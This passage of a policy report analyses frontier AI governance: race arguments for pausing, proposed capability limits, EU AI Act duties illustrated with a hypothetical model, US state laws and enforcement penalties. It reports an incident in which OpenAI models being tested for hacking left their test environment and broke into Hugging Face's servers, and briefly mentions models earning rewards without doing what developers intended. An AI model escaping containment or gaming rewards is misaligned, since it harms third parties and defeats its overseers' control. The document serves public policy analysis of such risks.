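A very careful developer can meet this condition easily. If its models create a risk of only 0.1%, the competitor's risk only has to rise from 3% to just over 3.1%. So the argument is much stronger for a company whose models are already fairly safe than for one whose models are dangerous. A developer that wants to use it has to show that its own absolute risk is low, and a competitor's weaker safeguards are not evidence of that.

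The argument also holds only if at least one competitor is close enough to take the developer's place, has worse safeguards, and is likely to continue. Customers and investors might then move to that company, which could use the money to build more powerful models. But a competitor may also slow down when nobody is chasing it. And if it is equally careful, customers moving to it does little harm.

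The length of the lead also matters. A company that is six months ahead and needs three months to improve its safeguards can stop, finish the work and still release first. Anthropic's commitment to wait when it is clearly ahead reflects this. With a lead of only one month, the same pause would let a competitor overtake the company, but the public would be worse off only if the competitor then caused more harm than the pause prevented.

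Influence is the hardest part to establish. Anthropic believes that staying among the leaders lets it do safety research and shape policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), makes the related point that when many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. If one company's research makes all the others' models safer, losing that research could easily outweigh a 0.1% risk.

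But a developer can also have influence by holding back. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, which then included the promise to wait. Anthropic had much less success using its thresholds to persuade governments and the rest of the industry. Its history therefore supports the case for influence by example at least as much as the case for influence by leading the race.

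OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Both companies were able to pause temporarily without a binding agreement, but neither pause has lasted long enough to show how a year out of the race would affect a developer's influence. A pause can also hurt a company's competitive position and still benefit the public.

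Any developer can use the collective action argument to justify continuing. If four companies each believe they are the careful one, all four will continue, and each can cite the other three as the reason. The argument is therefore more convincing as a case for an agreement than as a reason to go ahead without one.

### A limit for everyone

OpenAI has proposed such an agreement. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed pausing in coordination with rival developers at a staff meeting in September. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

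Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes proposed limits, each of which developers could pass only after showing that they had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Where the first limit was set would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would prevent careful developers from falling behind.

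They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the typical probability for one word. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. For example, developers might agree not to go below 3 until they could reliably monitor a model at that level.

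Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested this measure in November and published OpenAI's scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December, giving the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Developers rarely release such data, so the exchange made it a little easier for each to judge the other's progress.

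Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still sees serious drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same perplexity could have very different abilities. The measure is also easy to game, and a limit on it would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because OpenAI's August safeguards dealt largely with the dangers of that stage, including models that learn to earn rewards without doing what their developers intended.

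A broader measure could solve part of this, but not the problem of enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. A developer that suspected its competitors of cheating would again be in the position Anthropic's policy describes, knowing too little about them to tell what it had promised to do.

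To partly address the lack of information, Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If other developers did the same, each could check the others' progress without relying on rumours, and an outside body could judge whether the triggers have been met, which Anthropic now judges alone.

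Both companies also want governments involved. OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and voluntary standards that developers would start on now. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

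## What does European law require when a model carries systemic risk?

The EU AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the European Union to assess and reduce that risk, even if a competitor is careless. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this but lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Which models count

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish directly, the law uses computing power as a first test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

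A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt.

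The European Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as carrying systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria it lists include the number of users, scalability and access to tools. This matters because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing.

The threshold may also catch too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the frontier, for example by updating the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version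 of the Act.

Article 55 gives the developers of these models four main duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development.
- They must track serious incidents and report them.
- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse.

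The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

### Who signed the Code

Article 55 sets the duties without much detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail, and the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. They note that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

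The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms to which the safety chapter may never apply. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

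A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties under Article 55, but it must explain to the Commission why its own methods are adequate. Refusing to sign therefore gives a developer more freedom over its methods but less certainty that the Commission will accept them.

### One model from notification to release

Suppose a developer is training Heron, a model that writes and tests software. On 1 March the company realises that the training run will pass 10^25 operations, so it has to notify the Commission by 15 March. If it waits until that day, it has until 12 April to approve its safety framework internally. In any case, the framework must be in place at least two weeks before Heron goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, then gets an unredacted copy.

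The developer next identifies the risks. Every signatory has to assess four of them, however harmless its model looks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
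- **Harmful manipulation:** somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Code's examples include economic security and the concentration of power, so the developer could consider the decline of a whole occupation, if that decline depends on abilities found only in the most advanced models. Discrimination is also only an example, although the Act's recitals name it as a systemic risk. The developer has to analyse all four risks on the fixed list, but it can consider discrimination and conclude that its model creates no systemic risk of that kind.

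For each risk, the developer models how the harm could come about and writes scenarios. In one scenario for Heron, a criminal gang uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, write a program that exploits the flaw, and lock the patient records. The developer tests Heron on these steps, and the testers need tools and skills at least equal to the gang's. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test Heron, unless the developer searches early and finds none who are qualified, or Heron is no riskier than an earlier model.

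The developer then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The Code accepts either figures, such as a 1–2% yearly chance of €200–500 million in damage, or words such as "unlikely" and "high". A signatory can therefore comply without stating a numerical probability, which Campos and colleagues' method would not normally allow.

To judge whether the risk is acceptable, the developer uses risk tiers. These must be measurable, refer to the model's abilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Heron's developer bases its tiers for cyber offence on a set of 100 hacking tasks:

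| Tier | Tasks solved | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–39 | Usage rules and routine monitoring |
| 2 | 40–69 | Filters against requests for attack tools |
| 3 | 70–100 | The same filters, and identity checks on customers |

Heron solves 62 tasks, which would put it in Tier 2. But the Code also requires the developer to leave an "appropriate" safety margin for abilities the tests missed, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that people get around. It doesn't give a figure for this margin. With a margin of ten tasks, Heron counts as 72 and needs the Tier 3 safeguards, while with a margin of five it counts as 67 and stays in Tier 2. If identity checks would delay the release by two months and lose the company $50 million in sales, choosing a margin of five instead of ten would avoid that loss.

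The developer chooses ten, adds the identity checks and reassesses the risk. Under the Code, it may continue developing, selling or using Heron only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company explains the result in a model report to the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state what margin the company used. It must also describe how the company decided, what part outside evaluators played, and which future conditions would undermine the justification. For Heron, one such condition might be a new tool that lets it solve 80 tasks. The evidence includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office's staff can see what Heron did.

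The Office normally receives the report by the day of release. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The developer can release the model without the Office's approval, so a mistake in the margin could be discovered only after customers, and perhaps criminals, have the model.

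After release, the developer generally has to update the report on its most capable model at least every six months and report serious incidents by set deadlines. It has two days if Heron contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines apply only to events the rules cover. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar events in future may not have to be reported.

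### Where commercial judgement remains

Heron's developer wrote the tiers that it applied to its own product. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories choose their acceptable level of risk but have to fix it in advance, so they cannot adjust it just before a release. That is an improvement on the NIST framework, under which the refund agent's managers could see the sales forecast before choosing their acceptable level of risk. However, a signatory may update its framework. If Heron's developer moved the start of Tier 3 from 70 tasks to 75, the model would drop back to Tier 2 even with the larger margin. The rule does not clearly prevent such a convenient change, but the company would have to record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

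The Office also has trouble comparing one company's tiers with another's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different test methods, baselines and reporting formats. Completing seventy tasks on one company's test may be easier than completing forty on another's. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind these results, such as when a company stops testing. Companies could still choose differently, but they would have to show that they had made a choice. This would make unusually lenient developers easier to spot, but it wouldn't make them easier to stop.

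Benefits cannot count in the final decision. Even if Heron would save European businesses €2 billion a year, its developer could not release it with a risk it had found unacceptable. Benefits might count earlier, when the company decides where a tier begins and how to justify it. The Code neither lists nor expressly excludes them as a factor at that stage. But under its recitals, every provision should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which would make a sales forecast a poor justification for a higher tier.

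Under the Code, a model may count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model if it creates no new kind of risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation and some of the reporting. The developer must know the reference model well, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify. The Code permits minor increases in ability if they do not materially raise the risk. If each model became the reference for the next, these increases could add up, as they can in other assessments of marginal risk.

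A reference model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The second route is lenient, because nobody had to assess those older models under the Code. A company still cannot use an older model as a reference if it has reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

Security has a looser exception. A signatory need not follow the Code's rules against theft if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But this means that one company could exempt every less capable model from these rules by recklessly releasing a powerful model openly. It is unclear from the text whether a model that is weaker overall but better at hacking would qualify.

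The Code contains no equivalent of OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. A signatory that used such a clause in Europe would still have to show that its own model's risks were acceptable. The signatory might argue that its model adds little to an existing danger, since the Code directs signatories to gather information about other models on the market. It is unclear how far the AI Office would accept that argument.

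### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one signatory has turned these rules into company policy. It is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires, and also covers OpenAI's duties under a California law on frontier AI.

OpenAI counts any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident as a systemic risk. This threshold is much lower than the one in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

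OpenAI has three tiers for each of three risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. In cyber offence, a Tier 2 model substantially helps small organisations by removing obstacles to larger attacks. Tier 3 closely matches the Critical level that Astra reached in September. OpenAI describes the tiers in words and says it decides in advance which test scores may indicate that a model has reached a new tier. The summary does not give those scores, so outsiders cannot check whether a model came close.

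OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible safety margin, but the final judgement is "holistic", and the summary has no numerical margin like Heron's ten tasks.

The largest gap concerns harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four mandatory risks, but OpenAI's summary includes none for this one and describes the company's approach as exploratory. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release protects against influence campaigns better than testing before it. That is plausible, since a single persuasive message looks much the same whether it comes from a charity or a propaganda operation. But the Code requires a company to determine before release whether the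 risk is acceptable, and monitoring after release comes too late for that decision.

### Which measures do experts expect to work?

In 2024, before the Code existed, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 possible measures would effectively reduce each of four kinds of systemic risk. The survey took these four kinds from the Act's recitals. Each range below shows the lowest and highest agreement across the four.

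| Measure | Experts who agreed | Position in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Reports to authorities required |
| Assessing risk before release | 70–86% | Required |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Outside evaluation required, with exceptions |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% | No retaliation, as one sign of a healthy risk culture |
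| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% | Companies set their own tiers |

The Code includes most of what these experts favoured. The main exception is the last measure, which would stop the company from choosing its own limit. Experts were less united on it than on incident reporting, but a majority supported it for every kind of risk.

These figures record expert opinions, not results. Only about 8% of the sample, or six people, worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what developers expect to work. The experts also had to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. An audit that 87% of them would trust under those conditions could achieve much less if the auditor had two weeks and limited access. The experts agreed almost unanimously that the measures are technically feasible, which makes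 it harder for a developer to claim that these basic steps are impossible.

### Should companies assess uses instead?

Some critics of the European approach think developers are the wrong party to assess systemic risk, because harm comes from the way a model, its users and the institutions around them interact. Whether an attack on a hospital kills patients depends on the hospital's backups, its staff and the distance to the next hospital, none of which a test of Heron measures. The critics want the organisations that use AI to assess particular uses, with help from outside experts who understand the setting. They also doubt that companies should have so much control over assessing their own products.

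The objection is strong where the harm depends on how the model is used. A model's tendency to discriminate may matter little in a poetry generator but a great deal in a hiring system, and the employer knows more than the developer about how it will choose candidates.

But some dangers come from a model's abilities, whatever its intended use. Heron's developer sells it for writing software. Even if every honest customer assessed that use perfectly, the risk from the criminal gang would be no lower. A model could also escape its developer's control during training, before it has any customers. Somebody has to examine the model itself for these risks, and the developer has access to it first.

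The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, so European law does not have to choose between the two approaches. The critics' doubts about self-assessment are harder to answer. Outside evaluators and the AI Office can question a developer's conclusions, but under the Code the developer still defines the risk tiers, sets the safety margin and makes the initial decision on whether to release the model.

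## What can happen to a developer that breaks its framework?

In the earlier release example, a developer earned $200 million more by skipping three months of safety tests. Suppose it had promised those tests in its published framework. If the framework was voluntary, nobody could fine the company. If California law required the framework, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or half a percent of the gain. The European Commission and the victims of an accident could each demand far more.

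### Promises with no penalty

When a company breaks a voluntary promise, critics can publicise it, customers can leave and employees can resign. These responses depend on what the company publishes or somebody leaks. A company can also change a promise before breaking it. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to wait in February 2026 and explained why. It received some criticism, but no outsider had a legal right to enforce the old wording.

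The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and for now a company that breaks it breaks only a moral obligation. President Trump signed it with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) mentions that federal legislation could follow.

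The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a schedule for introducing technical controls |
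| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls and, if possible, had a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

The dates make some failures easy to spot, such as not having an auditor on 1 January. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The developer in the example could hire an auditor on 31 December, release its model in January and receive a critical audit in March without missing a deadline. The standards due in January are also internal.

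The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its rules. In a September coalition letter to the president, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the administration to publish it.

A company can also make its promise to someone who can enforce it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California got these commitments because OpenAI needed the state's approval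 to restructure, but the state has no such leverage over most developers.

### When a voluntary standard reaches a court

People harmed by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this already gives voluntary standards some legal force in the United States. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

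The same reasoning would count against the developer in the release example. Waiting would have cost $200 million and prevented $300 million of expected harm, so a court could find the early release unreasonable even if every competitor skipped such tests. Victims would also have to show that the tests would probably have prevented their accident. They have a good argument here, because the tests would have prevented three quarters of such accidents. If the figure were only 40%, the victims would probably fall short of the usual civil standard, "more likely than not".

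A claimant could use NIST's framework to show what reasonable care involves. NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan has breached its duty of care and would be liable for the damage that follows. This probably goes too far, because NIST tells organisations to apply the framework as suits their needs, and a missing plan matters in court only if having one would have prevented the harm. But a judge could well ask why a rich company ignored well-known advice that would have cost little to follow.

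A developer's framework could also be used as evidence in a negligence case. If the developer promised three months of testing, that suggests it knew about the danger and considered the tests practical. But American courts are often reluctant to treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, because that would penalise companies for demanding more of themselves than the law does. No court appears to have decided a negligence case over a catastrophic accident with a frontier model yet.

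Some states instead offer companies a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from some penalties if it follows a named voluntary standard. Texas has one in its Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026 and can be enforced only by the state's attorney general. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It also gets 60 days to fix a problem before the state can sue. The maximum penalty for a violation it cannot fix is $200,000.

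Colorado's legislature passed a similar defence in 2024. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it complied with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect and then reconsidered its text, so the 2024 version illustrates how a safe harbour can work but may not reflect the protection developers have today.

Colorado's act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, while Texas's mainly bans deliberate misconduct, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. Neither was written with frontier risks in mind. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of helping a terrorist would probably not break either act, so it would not need their safe harbours. A broader safe harbour based on NIST's framework would also be seriously flawed, because NIST lets each company choose its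 own risk tolerance. A company could set a very lenient one, document it properly and keep its legal protection.

Laws against deception apply more directly to broken frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that mislead customers, and they don't have to wait for an accident. They need to show that a company didn't do what it said. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because "We aim to test our models thoroughly" is much harder to disprove than "We test every model for three months before release."

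California's general law on unfair competition allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At the maximum, 80,000 violations would cancel the $200 million gain. A court could reach that number quickly if it counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors who bought them can also sue for their losses if the company misled them about something important to the price. A false claim to have run safety tests could qualify if skipping the tests led to an expensive accident or a ban. OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from the company a few days later.

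### California sues OpenAI

The most important attempt so far to punish a frontier developer for its safety practices began with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to KQED, a California public broadcaster, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests.

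Several states responded. Fifteen jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August. California sued in November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance and accusing it of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

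In its complaint against OpenAI, California blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. This is an allegation that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety. The state will have to prove it, and no court has ruled on it yet.

Public nuisance is a long-established area of law that covers interference with the rights of the public, such as polluting a river. A court can order the company responsible to stop and to pay for repairing the damage. In 2019, three companies settled a California public nuisance case over lead paint for $305 million. It is uncertain whether public nuisance law would cover an AI model that escapes from a test.

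The case also shows how hard it is to get evidence. California has the power to demand documents, but it says in its complaint that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, critics without this power are unlikely to learn what happened inside the company.

### State laws that make frameworks binding

California also has a law for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it.

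The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four failures:

- not publishing or sending a required document
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- not reporting an incident when the law requires it
- not complying with the company's own framework

Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, and only the attorney general can sue. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million. They also exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

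The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, believes OpenAI has already broken SB 53, which obliges the company to follow its Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's analysis. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra without publishing any of the risk tiers from that framework. It did assess the two models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had made prominent.

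OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It might argue that it assigned the tiers internally, or that the framework doesn't require it to publish them in the form the Midas Project expects. A court would have to read the framework closely to decide. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026, and California could collect up to $3 million for three. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 so far.

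The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in the law. According to Brookings, companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. But legislators had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, which for a loss of control means death or injury. The rule therefore didn't cover a model that broke into another company without hurting anyone. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

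New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature originally passed a much tougher bill, which banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines to their current levels, with the maximum for a first violation matching California's $1 million.

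Illinois passed a third law in mid-2026, modelled on the other two, according to KPMG (2026), the accounting firm.

### The European Commission's powers

The Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models by demanding documents, questioning the company and evaluating the model, either directly or through independent experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require further safeguards. It can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

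The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the duties, withholding documents, giving misleading information or refusing access to the model, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

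In Europe, breaking a framework is mainly evidence that the company failed its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that follows a weak framework can still be fined, because the European Commission can decide that the framework itself was inadequate. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026 and does not appear to have fined any developer under them.

A recall might deter a developer more than a fine. If a quarter of the $200 million in the release example came from Europe, a three-month suspension there would cost about $50 million, and customers who switched to a competitor might not return.

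### Are the fines large enough?

To show the scale of a fine in 2026, the table compares one maximum penalty under each rule with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion and with the $200 million gain.

| Rule | Who can act | Maximum penalty | Share of the $200 million gain | Share of $13 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | None | 0% | 0% |
| Texas act | State attorney general | $200,000 for a violation the company cannot fix | 0.1% | 0.0015% |
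| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.5%, then 1.5% | 0.008%, then 0.023% |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of turnover, here $390 million | 195% | 3% |

A company with $13 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 40 minutes. California would need to prove 200 violations, each with the maximum penalty, to take away the gain from the early release.

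A company that cares only about money will also consider the chance that it escapes punishment. A fine deters it only if

chance of the fine × size of the fine > gain from the violation

If a violation gains a developer $200 million, the European maximum fine of $390 million outweighs the gain on average only if the chance of being fined is above 200/390, or about 51%. If the Commission caught only one such violation in ten, the maximum fine would cost the developer an average of $39 million per violation, leaving it $161 million ahead. The maximum rises with a company's turnover, though. Alphabet, Google's parent, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so 3% of the whole group's turnover would be over $12 billion.

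The American fines are better suited to preventing smaller failures. Publishing a risk tier costs almost nothing once a company has done the assessment, so a $1 million fine and some bad publicity are a good reason to publish it, though a poor reason to delay a valuable product. The California and New York laws can therefore make developers produce documents, but their fines alone can hardly change a large release decision.

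### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

The American fines may not survive, because federal law can override the state laws that impose them. This is called pre-emption, and it happens when state and federal law conflict or when Congress decides to take over a subject entirely. The White House has proposed pre-emption for AI, but its plan was not yet law when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected the text in July (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

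KPMG warns that the administration might also challenge state laws under an earlier executive order. The president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state, but he cannot repeal its laws by himself. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* recounts that Congress rejected an earlier ban on state AI regulation and that 36 attorneys general from both parties later opposed another attempt.

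For now, the state laws may influence developers well beyond California, New York and Illinois. The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, partly because the three states have such large economies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to the state laws. A federal law might therefore keep the frameworks and change who enforces them. If it overrode the state laws without replacing them, the fines in California and New York would disappear, and its wording would determine whether negligence and deception cases could continue.

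### Can a developer lower the standard it has to meet?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking rules it wrote itself. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini. A framework has to cover certain topics, such as capability thresholds and cybersecurity, but the law sets no standard for how strict the framework must be.

SB 53 can punish the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises that its filters will stop 95% of attacks, and they stop 93%. Another promises "appropriate safeguards" and stops 60%. The first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can plausibly argue that its safeguards were appropriate. A lawyer would probably advise the first company to remove the number. The law could therefore make developers less willing to publish the measurable limits that Campos and colleagues recommend.

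A company can also change its rules shortly before it would break them. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish a significant change and the reasons for it. For example, it could drop a three-month testing requirement on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and not publish the change until 31 March.

Defenders of the law reply that publication makes such behaviour visible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind publication. Companies design the safety measures and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use this information to write better laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than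 detailed rules can.

The dispute over OpenAI's missing tiers partly supports them. A small nonprofit with no legal powers compared two sets of public documents and found an apparent breach. It can now ask the attorney general to go to court, whereas before SB 53 it could only have complained about a broken promise.

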